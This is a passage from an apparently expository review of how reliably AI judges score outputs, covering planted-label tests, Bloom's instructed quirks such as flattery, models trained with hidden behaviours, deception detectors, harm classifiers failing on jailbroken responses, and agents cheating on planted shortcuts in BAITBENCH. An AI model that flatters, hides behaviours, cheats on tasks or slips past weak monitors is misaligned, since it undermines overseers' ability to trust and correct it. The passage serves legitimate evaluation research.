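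For graded scales, the software also generates a new response for each score level. For transcripts of AI agents, one model plans which messages to change and another rewrites them one by one, so that the agent either breaks the rubric or satisfies it.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, PERSUADE consists of school essays graded from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks for agents. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict on the first three benchmarks, averaged across the four judges.

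| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 50% | 63% | not run |
| Format (average of three tests) | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter version | 73% | not reported | 48% |
| Repeated runs | 83% | 68% | 38% |

On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict 83% of the time when nothing had changed, but only 50% when the right answer had reversed. Individual judges ranged from 30% to 70% on the reversed items.

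On AgentHarm, where Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet, Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had an accuracy of 81% and a J of 0.625, but their errors differed. Opus missed 5 of 16 planted violations and raised 1 false alarm on 16 compliant transcripts. Gemini missed 2 violations and raised 4 false alarms. With so few transcripts, this difference could be due to chance.

Dev and colleagues conclude that no judge was reliable everywhere. Llama 4 Maverick came first or close to first on all four benchmarks and was by far the cheapest. The ranking is uncertain, though, because most tests used only 10 to 16 items, which gives a judge's score on a single test a margin of error of roughly 25 to 30 points. The conclusion that no judge was reliable everywhere is safer, because every judge scored 40% or lower on at least one test with yes-or-no verdicts, where guessing would score about 50% on average.

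The study also concludes that format changes usually harmed judges' performance more than changes in wording or meaning did. Its scores do not establish this, because they mix stability with correctness. If a judge gives an essay a 4 when the correct grade is 3, and gives it a 4 again after someone adds blank lines, the software records a failure even though the blank lines had no effect.

Repeated runs offer a baseline because their items are unchanged. The paper's evaluation protocol implies that the software scored these items against the correct labels too. If so, the judges matched the expected grade on 38% of unchanged PERSUADE essays and 43% of reformatted ones, so reformatting did not visibly reduce their accuracy. It may have done so on HarmBench, where the share of correct verdicts fell from 68% to 56%. A better test would compare each judge's verdict on the edited item with its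 verdict on the original, and report its accuracy separately.

Requiring an exact match is also a harsh standard for essays. In one of the format tests, GPT-4o's grades were off by 0.7 points on average and had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the correct ones.

### When the edit itself is faulty

A planted item has a known label only if the edit did what the researchers intended. Edits that change length are especially risky. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. In an early batch, most readers thought that 31 of the 46 padded sentences claimed more or less than the originals.

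A filter for such phrases cut this to 5 of 46, but the readers still disagreed too often. One of them thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim. The researchers eventually dropped both kinds of length edit. RAND's test of longer versions adds explanation and assumes quality stays the same, so a judge may sometimes be right to change its score.

Label flips can fail as well. Dev and colleagues had to correct 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that were meant to contain violations, mainly because the rewriting model's safety training interfered. The same problem could arise on FORTRESS when a safe response is rewritten as a dangerous one. The reviewers there found nothing to correct, but if some responses were only partly flipped, the judges' 50% understates their ability.

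Ludwick and Hsiao object to using the same edits for every criterion. Formatting doesn't affect whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it matters for professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. Their tool, SANE, has a model read the judge's criterion and write tests to suit it.

They compared SANE with RAND's software on five criteria, without human review of either. A GPT-5.2 panel judged about 61% of the possible RAND cases valid, and 57% of SANE's. SANE produced 108 distinct tests that met their criteria, compared with 7 from RAND's fixed set, so its advantage was in the number of suitable tests rather than the quality of each case.

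Ludwick and Hsiao also checked whether the tests identified good judges. They ranked 11 models by how well each model's scores separated summaries that humans had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful. The rank correlation with this order was 0.85 for SANE's pass rates and 0.10 for RAND's. Judges of very different ability had similarly high pass rates on RAND's tests, perhaps because most of those tests only require a verdict to stay the same. The comparison was made by the makers of a rival tool and covers one criterion and few judges, but it is a reason not to treat a high pass rate as evidence of discrimination.

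Even when a label is right, a judge can sometimes find it without understanding the item. In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is correct on 59.7% of pairs, according to *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. In another set, where the labels depended on how the researchers had generated each answer, a program using only surface features picked the right answer in 99.6% of pairs, so a judge could do very well on that set by noticing style.

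One remedy is to change the sources and leave the answer as it is. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges that assess answers based on source documents, has a model choose a fact that appears in both the answer and the sources, then rewrite every source passage that states it. The same answer is then correct with the original sources and wrong with the rewritten ones, so a judge can't use its length or style to tell the two cases apart.

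*BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple rules to damage a response, such as altering its numbers or deleting its last sentences. Another rule catches judges that reward length by repeating sentences, which makes the response longer but worse. Such rules are easy to apply and work in many languages, but real errors are often subtler.

### Planted quirks and the validation of Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour that the user describes. The tool works in four stages. First, a model works out what the description means. Second, a model invents situations that might bring out the behaviour. Third, another model plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test. Fourth, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the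 share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Nobody knows how often ordinary models show most of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues made models that should show them more. They wrote instructions that gave Claude models ten quirks, including flattery, emotional bonding and increasing pep (growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on). For each quirk, they ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times. Neither the judge nor the model playing the user could see the instructions.

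Bloom clearly separated the two versions for every quirk but self-promotion, nine of the ten. When the researchers read the self-promotion transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so the judge had no difference to detect.

They also tested agreement by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and having 11 candidate judges (12 according to an appendix) score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt partly by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the 0.86 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

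As in any comparison of two models, if the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the gap between their flag rates is J times the gap in true prevalence. J is a property of the judge, but the gap in prevalence depends on the quirk and on the situations that Bloom invents. For self-promotion, that gap was close to zero, so even a perfect judge would have found almost no difference. The results also depended on which model played the user. With GPT-5, the gap in average scores for increasing pep was about 1 point, compared with about 6 for the other models. Opus 4.1 was the judge throughout, so the smaller gap probably reflects less effective conversations rather than a worse judge.

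A large separation is therefore good evidence that the scenario writer and the judge work in combination, but it does not determine J. A gap of 40 points could come from a J of 0.8 and a true difference of 50 points, or from a J of 0.5 and a true difference of 80. In either case, the gap would be easy to detect with 50 conversations per version. The test also labels whole models, not individual transcripts. An instructed model may behave normally in some conversations, and an ordinary one may misbehave, so researchers cannot treat every flag on the ordinary model as a false alarm.

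Agreement with human scores tests only how the judge scores individual transcripts, not whether Bloom's situations bring out the behaviour. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the judge is consistently harsh or lenient, which would change how many conversations reach the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by grouping scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human scores at the two extremes.

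The 40 transcripts also cover 12 behaviours, so there are only three or four for each. The correlation could be high overall even if the judge did badly on one behaviour. Anyone who uses Bloom for a new behaviour would need to score some transcripts of that behaviour by hand.

Gupta and colleagues also checked self-agreement by having judges score 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably.

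### How far planted cases resemble real ones

A judge that catches planted misbehaviour may still miss misbehaviour that arises naturally. An instructed quirk is likely to appear often and openly, so it is easier to spot than an occasional lapse.

Developers can instead plant a quirk by training, but the training can change the model in other ways too. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. Two of the models each showed the planted behaviour in about 71% of cases, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary chat. A judge could tell such a model from a normal one by noticing the damage. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a trained model has kept its general abilities and usual style, and they found that the training method affected both.

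Deception is particularly hard to plant because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers yet have the examples they need to test a detector. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to act as a dishonest character may just be playing a role. The prompt may even change what the model believes, so that its false statement is sincere.

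These objections apply most strongly to detectors of deceptive intent. Planted cases can still be useful for a judge that only has to spot false statements, especially if researchers first check what information the model has, as KnownLieBench did.

The most direct check is to collect real outputs and have people label them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this to test four judges, all existing models built or trained to detect harmful output. It used 6,642 responses that four models gave to harmful requests, some of them disguised to get past the models' safeguards. People rated each response from 1 to 5, and a 3 or more counted as harmful.

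Earlier studies had reported high agreement between such judges and people. In the audit, the judges' average accuracy was about 55% (the paper gives both 53% and 57%), which means a J of only about 0.1 on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. For undisguised requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 58% on Gemma 27B's.

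Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For a judge called JailJudge, the AUC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers had obtained the responses. The errors also distorted comparisons between ways of testing a model's safeguards. In one case, the method that looked most effective from the judge's verdicts came last after a correction for false alarms.

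However, to save labelling, the researchers kept only responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People considered just 22% of these harmful, so most were StrongREJECT's false alarms. Judges that share StrongREJECT's weaknesses will do badly on such a set even if they do well overall.

The imaginary judges show how large this effect can be. The Sensitive judge flags 90 bad and 90 good transcripts. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates across all 1,000 transcripts and shares half of its 90 false alarms with the Sensitive judge. Among the 180 transcripts the Sensitive judge flagged, it wrongly flags 45 of the 90 good ones, an FPR of 50%. If it still catches 90% of the bad ones, its J on these 180 is 0.40, compared with 0.80 on the full set.

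The audit therefore shows that these judges are poor at checking responses another judge has flagged, but not that they are close to guessing on all outputs. It also cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar models and styles from the effect of selecting flagged responses. Labelling a random sample of the responses that StrongREJECT passed would have helped to separate the two. The definition of harm may also have lowered the judges' accuracy, since people counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked.

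Still, the selected responses matter in practice, because safety tests often count a model as broken after a single flagged response. Adding more judges would not solve the problem, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the four judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were mostly wrong about them.

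## Scoring evaluators when no right answer is available

Planted tests need someone who knows the right verdict, or at least when it should change. For many judgements, such as the grade for a film review or the length of a prison sentence, nobody knows this. An analyst then has only the scores, and can study how one evaluator scores the same items on different occasions or how several evaluators' scores relate to each other.

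### The CWS index

In 2003, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure of expertise that uses only an evaluator's own scores. They argued that an expert must give different scores to items that differ, and similar scores to the same item each time. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides the first ability by the failure of the second:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

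Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, calculate both parts as mean squares. If a judge scores each of n items k times, then:

discrimination = k × (sum of squared distances between the item averages and the overall average) / (n − 1)

inconsistency = (sum of squared distances between the scores and their own item's average) / (n × (k − 1))

Suppose two judges each score four transcripts twice, on a scale of 1 to 9 for how bad the behaviour is.

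| | Scores | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge P | (1, 2), (4, 4), (6, 7), (9, 9) | 20.83 | 0.25 | 83.3 |
| Judge Q | (5, 5), (5, 6), (6, 5), (6, 6) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

Judge P's averages for the four transcripts are 1.5, 4, 6.5 and 9, and the overall average is 5.25. The squared distances from the overall average add up to 31.25, and doubling this and dividing by 3 gives 20.83. Judge Q's averages only range from 5 to 6, so the same calculation gives 0.33. Each judge repeats its score exactly on two transcripts and changes it by one point on the other two, so both would get the same result on a measure of self-agreement based only on these differences.

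A judge that scores at random has a CWS of about 1, because its item averages differ only as much as its noise makes them. With four transcripts scored twice, random scoring would produce a CWS above 6.6 about one time in twenty. Judge Q's CWS of 1.3 is no evidence that it can tell these transcripts apart, while Judge P's 83 is far higher than chance would produce.

### The link with the intraclass correlation

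CWS calculated this way is the F statistic that statisticians use to test whether groups differ, and it converts directly into an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variation that comes from the items. On average, the inconsistency equals the error variance, and the discrimination equals the error variance plus k times the item variance. The item variance is therefore about (discrimination − inconsistency) / k. Putting these two estimates into the formula for the ICC, and dividing everything by the inconsistency, gives:

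ICC = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

This ICC is 82.3 / 84.3 = 0.98 for Judge P and 0.33 / 2.33 = 0.14 for Judge Q. When every judge scores the same number of times, CWS and this ICC always rank the judges in the same order. The ICC cannot exceed 1, while CWS has no upper limit.

CWS also grows with the number of repeats, k. It is typically about 1 + k × (item variance / error variance), so if Judge P scored each transcript five times instead of twice, its CWS would rise to about 207 with no improvement in its judgement. Its ICC would stay at 0.98, which makes the ICC easier to compare between studies that use different numbers of repeats.

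Neither number shows whether the judge is right. Suppose Judge P misreads the scale and gives 9 to the best behaviour and 1 to the worst. Its scores become (9, 8), (6, 6), (4, 3) and (1, 1). Every distance between scores is the same as before, so its CWS is still 83.3 and its ICC is still 0.98, even though the best transcripts now get the worst scores. Weiss and colleagues describe a high CWS as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and warn that someone who responds consistently to an irrelevant feature can also get a high CWS.

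A language model with its randomness switched off usually has an inconsistency of zero, so its CWS is infinite whenever any two items get different scores, even if its judgement is poor. Repeating the identical prompt therefore provides little information, and making small changes to the wording is a better test of consistency.

### Does CWS track accuracy?

Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on two tasks with known right answers, to see how much an analyst could have learned without them. In the first, 20 students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Each problem appeared on a screen for 3 to 5 seconds, and each student answered every problem twice. In the second, 12 experienced golfers each made 42 putts towards a target from nine positions. The researchers calculated each golfer's CWS from how far the ball rolled, without using the target's distance or direction.

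The ranking by CWS correlated with the ranking by average error at 0.46 for the students doing arithmetic and 0.68 for the golfers, so CWS did capture some skill. But with so few people, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0 to 0.75 for the students and from 0.15 to 0.90 for the golfers.

CWS was a better guide to how well each student's answers correlated with the right ones. Weiss and colleagues ranked the students on this measure, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking by CWS. This makes sense because both measures ignore a constant error, such as always answering 10 too high, whereas average error counts it in full.

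The figures for average error may also be wrong. On the easiest sums, whose right answers ran from 33 to 194, one of the best students has a reported mean squared error of 0.75 and correlation with the right answers of 0.94. Errors that small would give a correlation above 0.999. The two calculations may have treated missed answers differently, but the mismatch still makes the 0.46 less reliable.

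Consensus did better than CWS on both tasks. The researchers ranked people by how far their answers were from the group's average answers, and this ranking correlated with the ranking by average error at 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf. Consensus probably did well mainly because everyone was aiming at the same target and their errors largely cancelled out. Including each person's own answers in the group average also helped a little. Weiss and colleagues recommend consensus only for tasks that people do reasonably well.

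Air traffic control offers evidence from a more realistic task. In simulations that Weiss and colleagues describe, CWS fell as the number of aircraft rose, and it kept rising with training after accident counts had stopped improving. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) also found CWS more sensitive to practice than operational errors were. Trained controllers make few errors, so error counts soon have little room to fall. However, the researchers recognised the time aircraft took to cross a sector as the best measure only after a series of studies, and being able to choose between several measures gives an analyst more chances to find one that behaves as expected.

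In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, 2009), qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in weather scenarios. CWS was unrelated to flight experience and did not differ significantly between the groups. The qualified pilots discriminated most, but the geography students were the most consistent, and these differences offset each other in the CWS ratio.

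Pauley and colleagues suspected that participants were remembering their earlier ratings, which would make them look consistent even if they had not judged the scenario again. In a second study, they added a task to interfere with memory and found that CWS was related to experience. That study included only qualified pilots, so it did not show whether the new version could be used to distinguish pilots from geography students.

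### How much depends on the items

A judge's CWS and ICC, like reliability in the clinical sense, depend on how much the items differ. Judge P's item variance is about 10.3 and its error variance is 0.25. If it scored a more uniform batch with an item variance of 0.25 and the same error variance, its CWS would drop from 83 to about 3 and its ICC from 0.98 to 0.50. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Judge Q's low score could therefore be due to the four transcripts being very similar. Only the comparison with Judge P, which scored the same four, suggests that Judge Q missed differences between them.

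This probably happened in the arithmetic study. The student mentioned above had a CWS of 16.8 when adding two-digit numbers and 41.1 when adding a two-digit number to a three-digit one. The second task is harder, but its answers are also much more spread out, from 221 to 1,075. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that CWS was poor at showing which problems were difficult.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* measured the effect for an AI judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether short science answers contained each of ten listed points. The study calculated KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that is closely related to the ICC and treats the ten points as repeated measurements of the same answer. On 180 answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for a set of verdicts with no errors. A judge that made no mistakes would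 therefore also score about 0.52, so the coefficient can't be read as Haiku's reliability.

When simulations in the same study held the judge's error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Realistic rates of judge error had a much smaller effect. With the most varied answers, raising the error rate from 0% to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04. The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck, because independent errors at Haiku's rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raises KR-20 as real differences between answers would.

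Correlations between judges depend on the items in the same way. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored 800 conversations. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all the conversations, but among conversations with the same chatbot, the correlation averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82.

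The more a chatbot's scores varied, the better the two judges' scores for it correlated (r = 0.95). The judges' scores were closest to each other on Claude Haiku 4.5, yet their rank correlation there was the second lowest. The 0.80 correlation therefore mostly shows that both judges could tell one chatbot from another.

Singh and colleagues attribute the low correlations to range restriction rather than poor judging. That is a fair point about the judges' general ability, but it does not make the results that depended on small differences more reliable. The study's planned tests compared conversations with the same chatbot, where the scores varied least. The two judges' scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 such tests, and in 7 of those the effects went in opposite directions. Singh and colleagues trace these conflicts to how the judges used the low end of the scale.

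An analyst who publishes such a ratio should therefore report how varied the items were and calculate the ratio on items like those the judge will face in use. Comparing judges on the same items removes most of the problem.

### Inferring discrimination from all the judgements

Latent-trait models pool the judgements of a whole panel, whereas CWS uses one judge at a time. In these models, each item has a true quality that nobody observes, and each judge responds to it more or less sharply. A computer searches for the item qualities and judge characteristics that would make the observed judgements most likely. Educational testers have long used such models to estimate pupils' ability and the properties of test questions from the same set of answers.

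Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, apply the idea to judges that compare two items at a time. Their model, BT-sigma, extends the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of paired comparisons into a ranking. If items i and j have qualities s_i and s_j, the probability that judge k prefers i is:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k))

The larger σ_k is, the less sensitive judge k is to differences in quality between items. If item i is better by one unit, a judge with σ_k = 0.5 prefers it 88% of the time, compared with 73% for σ_k = 1 and 62% for σ_k = 2. A judge with a very large σ_k chooses almost at random.

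The calculation uses no human labels. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of quality scores can fit all three preferences. When a judge's preferences contain many such cycles, or fit badly with the ranking that explains the other judges' preferences, the model assigns that judge a large σ, which reduces its influence on the final ranking. With only one judge, σ would be meaningless, because spreading the quality scores further apart would have the same effect as lowering σ.

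Qian and colleagues tried BT-sigma on eight small open models that compared news summaries. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's ranking and human scores, averaged over four criteria.

| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges' preferences | 0.451 |
| Bradley–Terry, with all judges equal | 0.494 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 |
| Best single judge (Gemma 2 9B), with Bradley–Terry | 0.504 |

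Most of the improvement over simple averaging came from the Bradley–Terry model, and only 0.011 came from treating the judges differently from one another. The panel was no better than its best judge, but identifying that judge with certainty would have required human scores, which BT-sigma did not need.

The estimates of sharpness (1/σ) also correlated with how well each judge matched human scores (0.72) and how rarely its preferences formed cycles (0.90). With only eight judges, the first correlation could be anywhere from near 0 to about 0.95. The results suggest that σ measures consistency more directly than accuracy. It also depends on a judge's confidence, because Qian and colleagues use the probabilities that a judge assigns and not just its choices. If two judges have identical preferences, the one that assigns more extreme probabilities will get the smaller σ.

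For scores on a scale, the usual choice is the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses it to combine several AI judges. For an item of quality θ, the probability that a judge gives a score of at least m is:

P(score of at least m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β_m)))

Here α is the judge's discrimination, and each step of the scale has its own threshold β_m. When β_m is 0, a judge with α = 2 gives a score of at least m to 88% of items of quality 1 and to 12% of items of quality −1. For a judge with α = 0.2, these figures are 55% and 45%, so its scores barely depend on quality. A strict judge has high thresholds, whatever its α. The model can therefore treat a constant gap in strictness as a different use of the scale rather than as unreliability. Two of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues differed in this way.

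Ahn drew 100 panels of five judges from ten language models and compared several ways of combining their scores. When the panels had only 50 items to learn from, the rank correlations with human ratings were as follows:

| Method | News summaries | Chat replies | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Average weighted by agreement with other judges | 0.534 | 0.718 | 0.448 |
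| Average without the judge that agrees least | 0.538 | 0.719 | 0.452 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

AGORA beat the plain average in at least 95% of the panels on each task, but the gain was small. Dropping the judge that agrees least with the others is much simpler, and it achieved about three quarters of AGORA's gain on summaries, about a third on chat replies and slightly more than the full gain on translations. Part of AGORA's advantage on summaries and chat replies comes from using scores on one quality, such as coherence, to improve its estimates of another.

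Ahn also proves that weighting helps more when judges differ more in reliability. In a simplified version of the model, when the variation between judges doubles, weighting needs about a quarter as many items to beat the plain average. If all the judges are equally reliable, estimating the weights only adds noise.

### One judge with several prompts

Researchers can also use the graded response model to examine a single judge. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave each judge four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The model treats the four versions as four raters of the same items. This avoids the problem of infinite consistency, because a judge with its randomness switched off can still change its scores when the prompt changes.

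Choi and colleagues report two main results for each judge. One measures how much the judge's use of the scale varies between prompts. The other is marginal reliability, another ratio of the same family as the ICC:

marginal reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (variance of the estimated qualities + average uncertainty of each estimate)

Choi and colleagues set a minimum of 0.7 for marginal reliability. None of the seven judges met both this minimum and the study's other standard on every criterion. Choi and colleagues say a low marginal reliability suggests that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that marginal reliability also depends on how varied the items are.

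The published results support the objection. On the criterion of whether a chat reply is understandable, all seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53, although they mostly passed when judging other qualities of the same replies. The low scores are therefore more likely to come from the criterion, which allowed only a yes or a no, or from a lack of variety in the replies, than from the judges themselves. Changing the scale for naturalness from three points to five raised the judges' marginal reliability from between 0.57 and 0.87 to between 0.91 and 0.95.

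High marginal reliability did not guarantee valid judgements either. On tests of AI-generated images, the judges' marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings of the same images. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models and the people were judging different things.

### Weighting judges by agreement with their peers

A simpler approach weights each judge in proportion to how well its scores agree with those of the rest of the panel. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) uses this approach in a system that ranks language models for a task without human labels. In one test, four judges scored code and summaries. The correlation between each judge's scores and automatic measures of similarity to a reference text was −0.04 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.17 for a Gemini Flash model, 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for a Claude Haiku model.

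Weighting by agreement gave GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest weight, 0.18, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the others. This raised the panel's correlation only from 0.238 to 0.246, still below the best single judge's. All of these numbers are rough because similarity to a reference text is a crude measure of quality.

The method helped more when the panel included broken judges. Apartsin and Aperstein added one judge that scored at random, one that always gave the same score and one whose scores fell as quality rose. The plain average's correlation fell to 0.126, while the weighted average's was 0.228 because it gave the broken judges almost no weight. Even with six random judges, the weighted average's correlation stayed at 0.25. A constant judge, which can pass tests based on raw agreement, fails here because its scores never vary with anyone else's.

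However, once a panel had five bad judges with a shared error and only four good ones, the five became the apparent consensus and received all the weight. The panel's ranking was then reversed.

### When judges share a bias

Agreement-based weighting and latent-trait models both assume that judges' scores are independent of one another once an item's true quality is fixed, as Ahn states explicitly. Under this assumption, only quality can make judges agree, so their agreement is evidence of quality. If the judges also prefer long answers, that shared preference will make their scores agree, and the calculation will count this agreement as reliability.

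In an invented example, a panel has four good judges whose scores each correlate at 0.71 with true quality. Their errors are independent, so any two judges' scores correlate at 0.5. Three more judges then join. In one version, the new judges score at random. In the other, they all reward length, which is unrelated to quality here, and their scores correlate at 0.8 with one another. The table shows the correlation between the panel's combined score and true quality.

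| Three extra judges | Plain average | Weighted by agreement | Weighted repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at random | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reward length | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0 |

A good judge's average correlation with the other six is 0.25 in both versions. A random judge averages 0, so it gets no weight and the panel improves. A judge that rewards length averages 0.27, so it gets slightly more weight than a good judge. Repeatedly recalculating the weights from each judge's agreement with the newly weighted panel gradually moves all the weight to the three judges that reward length.

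Apartsin and Aperstein say that their method fails only when the biased judges outnumber the good ones. In this example, three biased judges are enough to harm a panel with four good ones, because the biased judges agree with one another more closely than the good ones do. Judges who share a simple bias, such as one based on length, may well agree this closely, since length is easier to assess than quality.

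Apartsin and Aperstein recommend choosing judges from different companies, so that their errors are less likely to match. This can help. On one of their panels, GPT-3.5-turbo tended to penalise long answers and a small open model called SmolLM2 tended to reward them, and the average of the panel's four judges showed almost no preference about length. But in another of their experiments, three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave identical verdicts on all 573 answers to science questions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the answer key, so all three sometimes departed from it, on the same answers. Some of those cases may be faults in the key, but any others are mistakes that all three models made.

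Ahn checked panels that included two models from the same family, and AGORA still beat the plain average in about 96% of them. Shared errors affect the plain average too, so this result does not show that they are harmless. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias all its judges share. Qian and colleagues say the same of BT-sigma, which cannot distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

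*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that collecting more scores is not enough to tell judges' response to quality from their response to a surface feature such as length. In the simplest version of the argument, each judge's score is the sum of these two responses. Quality and length vary independently and by the same amount, and there is no noise. If quality and length swapped roles, the scores would follow exactly the same pattern, so even an unlimited number of scores could not show which was which. Separating them requires either an added assumption, for example that most judges respond more to quality than to length, or a different kind of data.

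Shin and Sala rewrite some items to change their length, formatting or order while keeping the content the same, and have the judges score both versions. Because both versions have the same quality, the difference between their scores reflects only the surface change and noise. Their method then reduces the influence of the combinations of judges that reacted most to the rewrites.

They tested this on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models. It gave the best results on 11 of the datasets. The headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error compared with the best earlier method, comes from a set of Yelp reviews. On the other five datasets with graded scores, the reduction was between 2.5% and 5%. On tasks with two possible verdicts, the largest gain in accuracy was 5.3 percentage points.

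The rewrites can be made without labels, but Shin and Sala used a separate labelled set to decide which kinds of rewrite to use and how strongly to correct for them. The method also corrects only for the features that someone thought to change. If a rewrite changes the quality as well, as when padded sentences added new claims in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the method would also correct for part of what the judges should be scoring.

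## When agreement and discrimination point in different directions

Judges that share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong, yet researchers often offer agreement as their main evidence that a set of labels is good. The argument is that an item has many possible wrong answers but only one right answer, so evaluators who give the same answer are probably right. This argument is weakest for yes-or-no verdicts, which have only one possible wrong answer.

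### Does agreement show that evaluators are right?

The argument does work if two evaluators' errors are independent once the truth about an item is fixed. In that case:

observed agreement − expected agreement = 2x(1 − x) × J₁ × J₂

Here x is the prevalence, and J₁ and J₂ are the two evaluators' values of Youden's J. Agreement above chance then means that both evaluators do better than guessing or both do worse.

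If judges are not independent, their agreement may be no evidence that they can discriminate. A copy of the Constant judge matches the original on all 1,000 transcripts, although kappa is undefined for this pair. Now suppose a judge flags the 100 longest transcripts, and length is unrelated to behaviour. Its J is about 0, but its kappa with its own copy is 1.

Different judges can make the same mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether AI agents cheat. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. People also labelled some of the runs. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, but the human label differed from theirs on 5 of the 23. The researchers chose difficult runs for human labelling, so the judges' overall error rate is probably lower than this suggests.

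In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue that high chance-corrected agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for good labels. It is not sufficient because shared mistakes count as agreement. Two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. Annotators who searched one collection of texts for names tended to miss the same difficult ones.

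Because of the kappa paradox, a project can get good labels from annotators whose agreement, as measured by kappa, is low. In Passonneau and Carpenter's example, two annotators are each right 90% of the time on a task where 95% of items belong to one category. If their errors are independent and equally common in both categories, their kappa is only 0.25. (The paper gives −0.05 because it uses 90% as the agreement rate.) Yet the majority verdict of five such annotators would be right about 99% of the time.

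Knowing which mistakes each annotator tends to make helps further. In another of the paper's examples, two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. Category 2 is four times as common as category 1, and the first two annotators often mistake it for category 1, while the third rarely makes the opposite mistake. A statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 uses these frequencies and error rates to give category 2 a probability of 89%, even though the majority chose category 1. Like latent-trait models, it assumes that annotators make errors independently, so it cannot correct a bias they share.

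### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

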